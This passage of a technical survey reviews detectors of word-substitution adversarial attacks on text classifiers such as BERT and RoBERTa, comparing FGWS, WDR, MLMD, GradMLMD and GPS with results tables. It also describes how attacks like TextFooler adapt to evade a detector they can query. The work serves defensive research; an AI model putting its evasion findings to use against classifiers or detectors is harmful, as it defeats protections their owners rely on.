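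These discriminators need real attacks to train on, and how many they need depends on the attack. With 100 attacked and 100 clean texts, a detector for DeepWordBug reached 95.0% accuracy, but one for TextFooler reached only 74.6% and kept improving until it had about 4,000 of each. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepWordBug's misspellings are obvious on the surface, while TextFooler's bad synonyms disturb meaning or grammar, which takes longer to learn.

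### What an attacked text reveals about the attack

If each attack program leaves its own traces, a discriminator can do more than raise an alarm. Xie and colleagues trained classifiers to infer three properties of an attack from the text it produced:

- whether the attacker had white-box access to the victim (74% accuracy);
- whether the attack changed words or characters (75%);
- whether it had any constraint to keep the language coherent (78%).

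Random guessing would score 50% in each case. The classifiers used the mean and variance of the activations in each layer of the attacked model and nearly always did better than classifiers based on BERT's sentence vector. They did much worse on other datasets.

The result for access is weaker than it looks because only two of the eleven attack programs, HotFlip and TextBugger, counted as white-box. A classifier could reach that accuracy by recognising patterns specific to these two programs, without learning any features common to white-box attacks.

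Xie and colleagues also used a detector that judges whole texts to find the altered words. With LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision, they flagged the words that contributed most to a text being classified as attacked. This gave an F1 of 63%, compared with 74% for their word-by-word discriminator. More of the words it flagged had actually been altered, but it missed more of the altered words, which makes sense because one odd word can be enough for the detector to classify a text as attacked. In "Hateful and dorky", for example, it did not flag the unchanged word "and", which the word-by-word discriminator had flagged.

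In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) extended this work to 1.5 million successful attacks from twelve attack methods on sentiment and abuse classifiers. They argue that many attackers will use whatever public program is most convenient, so identifying the program can help a defender trace them. Their best models distinguished attacked from clean text with 91.7% accuracy on average. When the models had to choose among eleven attacks and "clean", they were right 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

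Their results also indicate that a detector with enough attacked text to learn from can detect attacks almost as well without the victim's internal features. For attacks on RoBERTa, a BERT model that read only the text had a detection accuracy of 87.1% to 93.9%, depending on the dataset. Asthana and colleagues then added features of the text, scores from a language model, and the victim's probabilities, activations and gradients. These additions raised detection accuracy by at most 4.6 points and did not help on SST-2. They helped more with identifying which attack was used, raising accuracy by 3 to 10 points.

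### Attacks that have to pass the detector

The detection rates so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade it, in which the altered text had to have an anomaly score below 0.5 as well as change the label and stay similar to the original. With this added condition, BERT-Attack's success rate on MR fell from 84.7% to 13.9%, and TextFooler's fell from 80.5% to 35.2%. The results were similar when the victim model was RoBERTa or ELECTRA.

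Some decline was inevitable, since the condition rules out every text that the detector would have caught. If an attack made no attempt to adapt, its success rate would fall to the old rate multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector misses. The next table compares this figure with the actual result:

| Attack and dataset | Without the condition | Expected without adapting | With the condition |
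|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, MR | 80.5% | 15.9% | 35.2% |
| TextFooler, SST-2 | 61.0% | 5.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler, IMDb | 86.6% | 14.2% | 40.4% |
| TextFooler, MNLI | 86.5% | 10.7% | 38.3% |
| BERT-Attack, MR | 84.7% | 23.2% | 13.9% |
| BERT-Attack, SST-2 | 87.2% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| BERT-Attack, IMDb | 87.5% | 11.2% | 18.9% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | 89.8% | 12.2% | 15.2% |

TextFooler succeeded two to six times as often as it would have without adapting to the detector. When one synonym triggered the detector, TextFooler could often find another that did not. Ordinary detection rates therefore overstate the protection against an attacker who can query the detector. BERT-Attack hardly adapted, and on MR it did worse than if it had ignored the detector. This could happen if the condition also blocked intermediate texts that would have led to a successful one, but Wang and colleagues do not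 explain the result.

They conclude that most successful attacks are unnatural and that pretrained language models are more robust than earlier work had claimed. Some of their examples support this. In the companion study by Wang and colleagues, an attack changed "better" to "best" in a review, leaving "couldn't have done any best". A grammar checker found no new errors, and the change passed a standard similarity check. The general detector gave it an anomaly score of 97.6%, and most readers would agree that the phrase is unnatural.

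Human ratings from TCAB also suggest that some attacks change a text's correct label. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 attacked texts, and the median rating agreed with the original label in 67.6% of cases. Agreement was about 81% for abuse but only about half for sentiment. The rule was strict, since a median in the middle of the scale counted as disagreement for positive and negative texts. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and a classifier that labels the new text positive is right. Jin and colleagues, however, concluded from their human studies that TextFooler's texts were legible, grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals.

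The main weakness of the argument is that it relies on the detector to define "natural". Wang and colleagues trained the detector to separate the output of certain attack programs from the original texts, so a high score means that a text resembles that output, which overlaps with being unnatural but isn't the same. The TextFooler detector gave scores above 0.5 to 18.9% of the clean, human-written sentences in SST-2. A low score doesn't guarantee a valid attack either. SCPN turned praise for a film about a man and his work into "There's rarely a film of a man and his job", which scored 0.4% and is fluent but no longer praises the film.

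In the companion study, Wang and colleagues also plotted the general detector's h₀ vectors in two dimensions and found that undetected TextFooler texts lay close around the clean ones. They take this to confirm that the undetected texts are more natural. But the detector computes its score from the same vectors, so low-scoring texts should lie near clean text whether or not a reader would find them natural. Ratings by people who didn't know the scores would be better evidence.

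Wang and colleagues may be right about most attacks, but TextFooler still succeeded in 31% to 40% of cases with the condition in place. They agree that these undetected attacks are the real risk, and suggest training the detector on them and repeating the process. They did not test white-box attacks, which could use the detector's gradients to search for words that evade it.

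## Word frequencies from the training corpus as a detection signal

The discriminators described so far train on attacked text, often thousands of examples. FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), a detector that Mozes and colleagues first posted in 2020 and revised for a conference in April 2021, has no discriminator to train. It relies on the fact that word substitution attacks tend to insert words that are rarer in the victim classifier's training set than the words they remove. Its main input is a table of word counts from that training set, so its results show fairly directly how much such statistics help a detector.

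### How much rarer the substitutes are

Mozes and colleagues gave every word x a log frequency:

φ(x) = ln(1 + number of times x occurs in the training set)

An out-of-vocabulary word scores 0, a word with 80 occurrences scores 4.4, and one with 1,000 scores 6.9. They then attacked RoBERTa classifiers for IMDb and SST-2 with PWWS, the genetic attack and two simpler attacks. The first of these, random swaps, picks words at random and replaces them with random WordNet synonyms. The second, prioritised swaps, also picks words at random but uses the most damaging synonym. These are the mean log frequencies for three of the four:

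| Dataset and attack | Words removed | Words inserted | Words inserted, without out-of-vocabulary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random swaps | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| IMDb, genetic attack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| SST-2, random swaps | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| SST-2, genetic attack | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

On IMDb, PWWS lowered the mean natural-log frequency of the words it replaced from 6.9 to 4.4. Since e^2.5 is about 12, a typical substitute was about one twelfth as common as the original word. Excluding out-of-vocabulary words barely changes the gap, lowering Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) from 1.0 to 0.9.

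On SST-2, the frequency gap depends heavily on out-of-vocabulary words. Without them, the gap for PWWS shrinks to 4.8 for removed words against 4.0 for inserted words, and d falls from 0.9 to 0.4. If the log frequencies are normally distributed, a d of 0.4 means that a random removed word is more common than a random inserted one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The corresponding figure for IMDb is 74%.

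The size of the training set accounts for much of this difference. IMDb's training reviews contain 64,824 different words and SST-2's training texts only 13,845, according to the first version of the paper by Mozes and colleagues. In one of its examples, PWWS changed "A clever blend of fact and fiction" to "A ingenious blending of fact and fabrication". "Blending" and "fabrication" are ordinary English words, but neither occurs in SST-2's training set. Because out-of-vocabulary words score 0, their share can be calculated from the two means: about 12% of PWWS's substitutes on IMDb, 28% on SST-2, and nearly half of the genetic attack's on SST-2. So in a small training set, a word's count is often low because the set is small, and only sometimes because the word is unusual.

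Random swaps produced the largest frequency gap, although they are chosen without using the victim model and rarely cause it to misclassify the text. The drop in frequency is therefore mostly a by-product of replacing words with synonyms, because a writer's first choice tends to be a common word and most of its synonyms are less common. Frequency alone can't distinguish a successful attack from a text that merely contains rare words, so FGWS also uses the victim model's confidence.

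### Whether rare words cause the errors

Even when an attack inserts rare words, their rarity may not be why it succeeds. To test this, Mozes and colleagues wrote an attack that replaces random words with their rarest near-synonym. It fooled a BERT classifier on 17.2% of IMDb reviews, compared with 5.4% for random swaps. When the attack kept only replacements that lowered the classifier's confidence, its success rate rose to 54.6%. Prioritised swaps, which are chosen for their effect on the classifier regardless of word frequency, reached 71.5%. The attacks used slightly different synonym lists, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rarity helps an attack and that choosing words by their effect on the classifier helps more.

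Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, trained BERT on the usual texts plus copies in which they had swapped many important words for random neighbours in an embedding space. TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp restaurant reviews and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News items. No attack had produced the added texts, so much of TextFooler's usual success seems to come from words and combinations absent from the classifier's training data.

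### How FGWS works

FGWS undoes the supposed substitutions and checks whether the victim changes its mind:

1. It selects every word x with φ(x) < δ, where δ is a frequency threshold.
2. For each selected word, it collects WordNet synonyms and the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of general-purpose word embeddings (six neighbours for IMDb, eight for SST-2).
3. It picks the candidate with the highest count in the training set and inserts it if it is more common than x.
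4. It runs the victim on the original text X and the rewritten text X′. If y is the label for X, FGWS flags the text when f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, where f(X)_y is the victim's confidence in y and γ is the alarm threshold.

In the film review that PWWS had altered to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which restored the original sentence. The victim model's confidence in "negative" fell from 56.3% to 0.1%, a drop of 56.2 percentage points. DISP's repair lowered it to 20.7%, a drop of 35.6 points. With the threshold γ at 0.4, for example, only FGWS would have flagged the review.

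FGWS works if the common synonym moves the victim model's prediction back towards the original label, even if it doesn't recover the original word. The method also ignores context, since it looks up each word separately. In effect, it uses a word's relative frequency as a one-word likelihood.

Mozes and colleagues set both thresholds on held-out texts. For δ they tried eleven values, from the lowest to the highest word frequency, and kept the one that worked best against prioritised swaps. They then set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean texts. FGWS therefore needs some attacked text, but only to choose δ, and the attack can be crude. In the first version's tests with random swaps, detection generally improved as δ rose and got worse only when every word was eligible for replacement. The best threshold therefore makes many fairly common words eligible, as well as rare ones.

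Clean texts with unusual words are the obvious source of false alarms. One SST-2 review described "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music", which changed the label from negative to positive. In a favourable IMDb review, it changed "I wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" to "I disagree recommend this dvd". On average, such substitutions did little harm, lowering RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2.

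### The comparison with DISP

FGWS and DISP produce different kinds of detection output, so Mozes and colleagues had to adapt DISP. They used its published code to train one copy on each dataset, with 25 passes each for the discriminator and the embedding estimator. They then chose the pair of saved models that performed best on held-out texts in which they had replaced random words with WordNet synonyms. Only this selection step exposed DISP to WordNet synonyms.

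The FGWS paper evaluates DISP the same way as FGWS, by letting it repair the text and checking how the victim model's output changes, rather than by counting flagged words. In the first version of the paper, a text counted as adversarial if the repair changed its predicted label. The final version reports a false positive rate for DISP close to that of FGWS, which suggests that the confidence threshold was applied to both, although the paper does not describe this step. Judging by the victim model's output suits DISP well, because it avoids the many false alarms that come from rejecting every text with a flagged word.

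These are the results for attacks on RoBERTa:

| Dataset and attack | True positives, DISP | True positives, FGWS | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random swaps | 63.6% | 83.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| IMDb, prioritised swaps | 87.8% | 92.0% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| IMDb, genetic attack | 70.4% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 66.2% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| SST-2, random swaps | 66.2% | 61.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
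| SST-2, prioritised swaps | 69.1% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| SST-2, genetic attack | 57.2% | 57.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 59.6% | 65.6% | 69.6% | 74.2% |

The false positive rates were 9.4% for DISP and 9.3% for FGWS on IMDb, and 11.9% and 11.4% on SST-2. FGWS clearly did better on IMDb, where the word counts come from a larger corpus. On SST-2 it led in two tests, tied in one and lost in one. The loss, on random swaps against RoBERTa, means little because DISP caught only about seven more of the roughly 140 successful attacks than FGWS did. Those swaps cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.9% to 87.2% on 1,821 sentences.

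Strikingly, FGWS matched or beat DISP's two trained BERT models using a table of word counts. But DISP also covers misspellings, which FGWS was not designed for, and it was trained on crude edits rather than attacks like these. The comparison leaves open how FGWS would fare against a discriminator trained on real attacks, such as those of Wang and colleagues.

Many owners could not accept false alarms on a tenth of their clean texts. Mozes and colleagues also tested false positive rates of about 1% and 5%. At these two rates, across the four attacks, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacked texts on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2.

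### What the counts add to a synonym list

Replacing words with synonyms might disrupt an attack even without any guidance from frequencies. As a baseline, Mozes and colleagues built "naive word substitutions", which replaces only out-of-vocabulary words and chooses at random among related words that the victim's training set does contain. They tested it on two older kinds of classifier, a convolutional network and a recurrent one. The table gives F1 for the convolutional network, next to the share of out-of-vocabulary substitutes implied by the mean frequencies:

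| Dataset and attack | Out-of-vocabulary substitutes | F1, baseline | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random swaps | 20% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| IMDb, genetic attack | 5% | 37.9% | 83.5% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 11% | 45.4% | 83.9% |
| SST-2, random swaps | 47% | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| SST-2, genetic attack | 31% | 49.9% | 60.3% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 26% | 55.1% | 63.9% |

The baseline needs only a list of the words in the training set. It beat FGWS on random swaps in SST-2, where almost half of the substitutes were missing from that list. The IMDb list is long and includes most substitutes, so the baseline had little to replace. FGWS can detect the genetic attack and PWWS on IMDb because it uses how often each word occurs in the training set.

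### Attacks that choose common words

A detector that looks for rare words should miss an attack that inserts common ones. In one IMDb example, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", and the classifier's prediction changed from unfavourable to favourable. "Ancient" occurs more than 150 times in the training set. FGWS changed nothing in the review and did not flag it.

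Yoo and colleagues measured how much this matters across attacks. They gave FGWS every advantage by tuning δ separately on held-out texts from each attack. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught these shares of attacks on BERT:

| Attack | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 88.2% | 91.0% | 79.9% |
| TextFooler | 84.6% | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| TF-adj | 72.6% | 63.8% | too few attacks |
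| BAE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 34.7% |

Yoo and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the subtlety of BAE and TF-adj, since FGWS depends on rare words. For BAE this can only be part of the explanation. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the removed and inserted words occur in the training set when the victim is BERT, and found that BAE's substitutes were very rare. These are the medians:

| Attack | AG News, removed | AG News, inserted | Yelp, removed | Yelp, inserted |
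|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |

A second reason for BAE's success may be that its substitutes are seldom synonyms of the words they replace. Human raters judged on a scale from 1 to 7 whether swapping the original word for its substitute preserves a sentence's meaning. BAE's pairs averaged 1.6 and TextFooler's 3.9. If an attack replaces "good" with "insipid", FGWS can find the rare word, but the common synonyms of "insipid" are words like "dull", so the rewritten text stays negative and the victim's confidence hardly changes.

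BERT-Attack is harder for any count-based detector to catch because its substitutes were nearly as common as the originals. It still fooled BERT on 79% of AG News texts and 93% of Yelp reviews. Hauser and colleagues suspect that this is because its limits on similarity are loose. An attack that has to stay close to the original meaning has few candidates and ends up with words that appear rarely or never in the training data, while BERT-Attack can choose a common word that has more effect on the model's prediction. Its pairs averaged only 2.3 for meaning, so many of its texts may no longer fit their original label.

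Word counts broken down by class do retain a signal here. On Yelp, 75% of the words that BERT-Attack removed were relatively more common in reviews with the text's true label, compared with 36% of the words it inserted. FGWS does not use this information, which would require labelled training data as well as word counts.

People can find substitutes that are common words and keep the meaning. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 IMDb reviews that crowdworkers had altered word by word to fool RoBERTa. The researchers kept only texts whose sentiment other people judged unchanged. The humans' substitutes were on average about half as common as the words they replaced (d = 0.2), while TextFooler's were a twelfth as common (d = 0.8). If the differences are normally distributed, about four in ten human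 substitutes were more common than the original word. The crowdworkers needed about 11 queries per text, compared with some 140,000 for one automated attack. The study did not test FGWS on these texts, but they contain much less of the signal it depends on.

### Forcing an attack to keep the frequency constant

An attacker who knows about FGWS could require every substitute to be as common as the original word. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that the attacks had far fewer candidate substitutes and became substantially less effective. They give no figures and do not report whether FGWS caught the attacks that still succeeded, leaving the question to future work.

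An attacker also does not need substitutes of equal frequency. A substitute escapes FGWS if its count is above δ, if no listed synonym is more common, or if the more common synonym has the same effect on the victim model. An attacker with access to the detector could run it on each candidate text, as Wang and colleagues did with their anomaly score. This would properly test FGWS against an informed attacker, which the preliminary experiments do not do.

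Yoo and colleagues tested FGWS on stronger versions of TextFooler and PWWS, which keep changing words after the label has flipped. FGWS's AUC on IMDb rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. But they designed these attacks to evade detectors that use the victim model's internal features. Changing more words gives FGWS more rare words to find, so the result doesn't show how well FGWS would detect an attack designed to evade it.

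### Counting word pairs

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the frequency analysis from single words to n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. They define the n-gram frequency of a text of L words as the average training-set count φ of its n-grams g:

Φₙ(x) = [φ(g₁) + … + φ(g_{L−n+1})] / (L − n + 1)

Here φ is the plain count, without a logarithm. An attack shows "n-gram frequency descent" if Φₙ is lower for the altered text than for the original.

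Word-pair counts can expose a substitution that single-word counts miss. In "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread", an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning". "Stunning" occurs 22 times in the training set and "impressed" 6 times, so a detector that looks for rare words would rate the replacement as less suspicious than the original. But the training set contains neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by", whereas "be impressed" and "impressed by" occur 1 and 4 times.

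Lu and colleagues ran six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attack, on three kinds of classifier for IMDb and AG News. The average frequency changed as follows:

| Length of sequence | Fell | Unchanged | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Word pairs gave the most consistent result. Longer sequences are so rare that the original and altered versions often both have a count of zero, which explains 97% of the cases where the count did not change.

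These percentages are not detection rates. Lu and colleagues compared each altered text with its original, which a detector never sees, and a clean text also contains many word pairs that are new to the training set. They do not report how often a harmless synonym swap lowers the pair frequency, but it probably does so most of the time, because a writer's original word usually fits the surrounding words better than a replacement.

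They used the finding to train more robust classifiers instead. Adversarial training normally uses gradients to find the most damaging substitutes, but they used word frequencies to find the rarest ones. Average accuracy under attack on IMDb rose from 10.7% to 67.8% with single-word counts and 69.3% with pair counts, compared with 68.2% with gradients. On AG News, pair counts again did better than single-word counts, but slightly worse than gradients. Frequency evidently accounts for much of what makes a substitute damaging, but whether pair counts would improve FGWS remains untested.

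### Counts from an outside corpus

All these counts come from the victim model's training set. An owner who has lost that set could take counts from general English text instead, and FGWS would otherwise run unchanged. No published work appears to have tested this. ADFAR uses a general frequency dictionary, but only to choose words for rewording.

The closest experiment, in *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity* (Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues, 2019), tried to detect paraphrases generated by SCPN rather than word substitutions. The detector combined word counts from Web 1T, a collection based on about 95 billion sentences from web pages, with measures of coherence, sentence length and grammatical patterns. On 1,489 film review sentences and as many paraphrases, split between training and testing, it was 82.0% accurate, compared with 77.0% for the best earlier method.

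In their data, the attacked texts contained slightly more common words than the originals. For example, SCPN replaced "reactions" with "responses", which is almost three times as frequent on the web. FGWS is built to look for less common words, so better word counts would not help it against such an attack. A trained detector can learn from examples whether attacked texts contain more or less common words.

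Word counts from an outside corpus could help or hurt the detection of word substitutions. "Odoriferous" is rare in any corpus, and counts from a large one would separate it more reliably from words that SST-2's training set happens to lack. BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained on far more text than their task's training set, so general counts may better predict which words they handle badly. But "fabrication" would no longer look unusual, and the victim model might still misinterpret it because no film review in its training set contains it. General counts could also steer FGWS towards replacements that are common in English but rare in the victim's task data. Running FGWS on IMDb and SST-2 with each set of counts would show which effect is larger.

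## Discriminators trained on how the classifier reacts

FGWS uses word counts to find suspicious words, but it flags a text only if replacing those words makes the victim classifier less confident. Several later detectors rely only on changes in the classifier's output. They remove or hide words one at a time and use the resulting changes to decide whether someone has altered the text.

Attacks usually stop once the label flips, so the wrong label often depends on one or two substituted words. If a detector removes one of them, the classifier tends to return to the original label. A clean text usually contains several words that support its label, so removing one seldom changes the prediction.

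### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, turned this idea into a score called the word-level differential reaction, or WDR. WDR uses the victim's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For a text x with predicted label y*, WDR replaces the word xᵢ with a marker for an unknown word, runs the victim f again and computes

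WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y* − max_{y ≠ y*} f(x without xᵢ)_y

The result is positive if the victim's label stays the same and negative if it changes. WDR also works with a victim that returns only probabilities, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities.

In one example, a reviewer called a film "absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and a "sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the victim's label went from negative to positive. These are the scores for four words:

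| Word removed | Original review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Without "tough", the logits are −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, a difference of −3.64. The probability of "positive" drops from 98.2% to 2.6%. Removing "worst" from the original review still leaves the victim classifier's probability of "negative" at 96.9%.

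Removing the substitutes changes the attacked review's score most, but the score has become sensitive to the removal of words throughout the text, including those the attack left unchanged. Removing the unchanged word "absolutely" lowers the score by 3.23, compared with 0.03 for the original review.

Mosca and colleagues sort the scores of all the words in a text, pad the list with zeros to a fixed length and give it to a discriminator. The sorted list contains neither the words nor their positions. The discriminator is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of small decision trees (29 in this case). They trained it on 1,500 attacked and 1,500 clean IMDb reviews. Five other kinds of classifier had F1 scores between 90.4% and 92.0%, compared with 92.4% for XGBoost, so the choice of classifier matters little. In an analysis of the trained discriminator, the first three scores in the list had the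 most influence. This fits Mosca and colleagues' observation that replacing two or three words is enough to attack most sentences.

They compared WDR with FGWS on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. WDR's F1 was 92.1% on IMDb and 93.6% on AG News, while FGWS had 89.5% on both. The difference in recall on IMDb was larger, at 94.2% to 82.7%, but their scores imply that WDR also wrongly flagged about 10% of clean reviews, compared with 2% to 4% for FGWS.

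Mosca and colleagues also lowered WDR's alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.15. Recall rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, but the share of clean reviews falsely flagged rose from 10.5% to 17.7%. They recommend a low threshold where a missed attack would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. But with 100 clean texts for every attacked one, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 8.3% to 5.3%.

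WDR runs the victim classifier once for the original text and once for each word, or 216 times for an average IMDb review of 215 words. It needs no gradients, but its training examples have to come from attacks on the classifier.

### Hiding a word and refilling the gap

A marker for an unknown word makes a sentence unnatural, which can disturb the victim even if the text is clean. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, therefore fill each gap before consulting the victim. Their detector, MLMD, has four steps:

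1. It masks each word of the text in turn.
2. RoBERTa proposes the three most probable words for the gap, which gives three complete texts.
3. The victim labels each of these texts.
4. MLMD computes the share of them that keep the original label, and flags the text if this share is below a threshold.

For a text of n words with k proposals per word, the score is

S(x) = (1 / nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[z(uᵢⱼ) = z(x)]

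Here z is the victim's label, uᵢⱼ is the text with the j-th proposal in place of word i, and 1[…] is 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise. A 20-word sentence gives 60 refilled texts. If an attack replaced two words and every proposal for those two restores the original label, the score is 54/60, or 0.90. Clean texts score close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the method works because attacked texts lie outside the region that ordinary texts occupy. A masked language model has learned what ordinary text looks like, so its proposals move an attacked text back towards that region and leave a clean one roughly where it was.

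MLMD needs a threshold but no trained discriminator. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. They describe no separate set of texts for this step, so their results may be slightly optimistic. Someone without attacked texts could instead set the threshold to give a fixed rate of false alarms on clean texts, as Mozes and colleagues did.

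The MLMD paper also tests a discriminator trained on the victim's confidence in each refilled text, using the same difference as WDR. It did only slightly better than counting labels. MLMD can therefore protect a victim that returns labels without probabilities, which WDR cannot do.

In a follow-up, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, report results for three datasets. Each test used 500 clean and 500 attacked texts. These are the accuracies for attacks on BERT:

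| Dataset and attack | FGWS | WDR | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 89.1% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 87.8% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 89.2% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 88.0% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 82.1% | 78.7% | 83.7% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 76.9% | 79.0% | 87.4% |

On AG News and IMDb, the results for WDR and MLMD are too similar to tell which is better with 1,000 texts. MLMD has a clearer lead on other victim models. For example, on PWWS attacks against a convolutional network trained on AG News, MLMD was 96.4% accurate and WDR was 91.3% accurate.

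Both methods do worse on SST-2, and WDR falls below FGWS there on PWWS. Mosca and colleagues also had trouble with short film reviews. They explain, convincingly, that a clean sentence of 20 words may depend on a single word for its label, and removing that word has the same effect as removing a substitute.

To test how much the refilling contributes, Zhang and colleagues gave the victim the masked texts directly. On AG News, this lowered MLMD's accuracy by between 1 and 5 percentage points in most tests, leaving it about as accurate as WDR. Most of the signal therefore comes from how the victim's output changes when a word is missing, and the language model adds a modest improvement.

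Another of their experiments bears on whether a detector needs data from the victim's task. Training RoBERTa further on unlabelled AG News or IMDb text, so that its proposals would suit the task better, raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. Choosing a better general model can matter more. For TextFooler attacks on BERT with AG News, replacing BERT with RoBERTa as the source of proposals raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.3%, and the further training lowered it to 98.1%.

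### What gradients save

MLMD is expensive. With three proposals per word, a review of 215 words takes 215 runs of RoBERTa and 645 runs of the victim, in addition to the run that gives the original label. The 2025 version, GradMLMD, skips words that probably don't matter. It computes an importance score for each word t:

I_t = ‖∂L / ∂e_t‖

Here e_t is the word's embedding and L is the victim's loss for the label it predicted. The score measures how much the loss changes when the embedding changes slightly. A single backward pass through the victim gives the scores for all words, and GradMLMD then masks only the 30% of words with the highest scores. For the same review, this reduces the number of runs to 65 for RoBERTa and 195 for the victim.

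F1 fell by no more than half a point in most of the 48 combinations of dataset, victim classifier and attack, and rose in some. It fell more noticeably in five combinations, including by 1.1 points for PWWS attacks on a recurrent network trained on AG News.

To see why so many words are dispensable, Zhang and colleagues looked for words where at most one of the three proposals changed the label. These made up at least about 70% of the words, and ignoring them lowered F1 by at most 0.9 points. On average, 86% of the words that the gradients marked as dispensable belonged to this group, but so would about 70% of words chosen at random.

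Random masking is a better test of how much the gradients help. When Zhang and colleagues masked words at random, F1 improved markedly until about half the words were masked and only a little after that. An owner without access to gradients could therefore get much of the same reduction in the victim's runs by masking every second word. Another option is to use one proposal per word instead of three, which lowered accuracy only slightly and cuts the victim's runs by two thirds.

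GradMLMD also gives up MLMD's main practical advantage, because its gradients require full access to the victim.

### Measuring how far the text's vector moves

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look inside the victim instead of at its output. GPS averages the vectors in the victim's last layer to get one vector e(T) for the whole text T. It ranks the words by the same kind of gradient score as GradMLMD and masks the top K words one at a time, with K = 20 in most experiments. For each masked word k it measures the cosine distance between the old and new vectors:

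s_k = 1 − e(T) · e(T without k) / (‖e(T)‖ ‖e(T without k)‖)

The distance is 0 if the vector's direction stays the same, and it increases as the direction changes. In the extended version of the paper, Tuck and Verma (2025) give the example of an attack that changes "awful" to "terrible" in "The film was severely awful". Masking "terrible" in the attacked sentence gives a distance of 0.028, compared with 0.012 for "severely" and 0.010 for "film". Masking "awful" in the original sentence gives 0.014.

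GPS then records two numbers for each word in the text, its distance and its importance, with zeros for words outside the top K. A BiLSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a sequence in both directions, classifies this trace as attacked or clean. Unlike WDR, GPS keeps the scores in the order of the text. For each combination of dataset, victim and attack, Tuck and Verma generated 5,000 training texts, half of them attacked, and 1,000 test texts.

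They used AG News, IMDb and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as victims. Averaged over these six combinations, the accuracies were:

| Attack | GPS, ranked by gradient | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |

The sharpness detector measures how steeply the victim's loss can rise near the text. Tuck and Verma summarize GPS's accuracy as over 85%, which is correct on average but not for BERT-Attack. On that attack, its accuracy was below 85% in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and as low as 75.5% for DeBERTa on IMDb.

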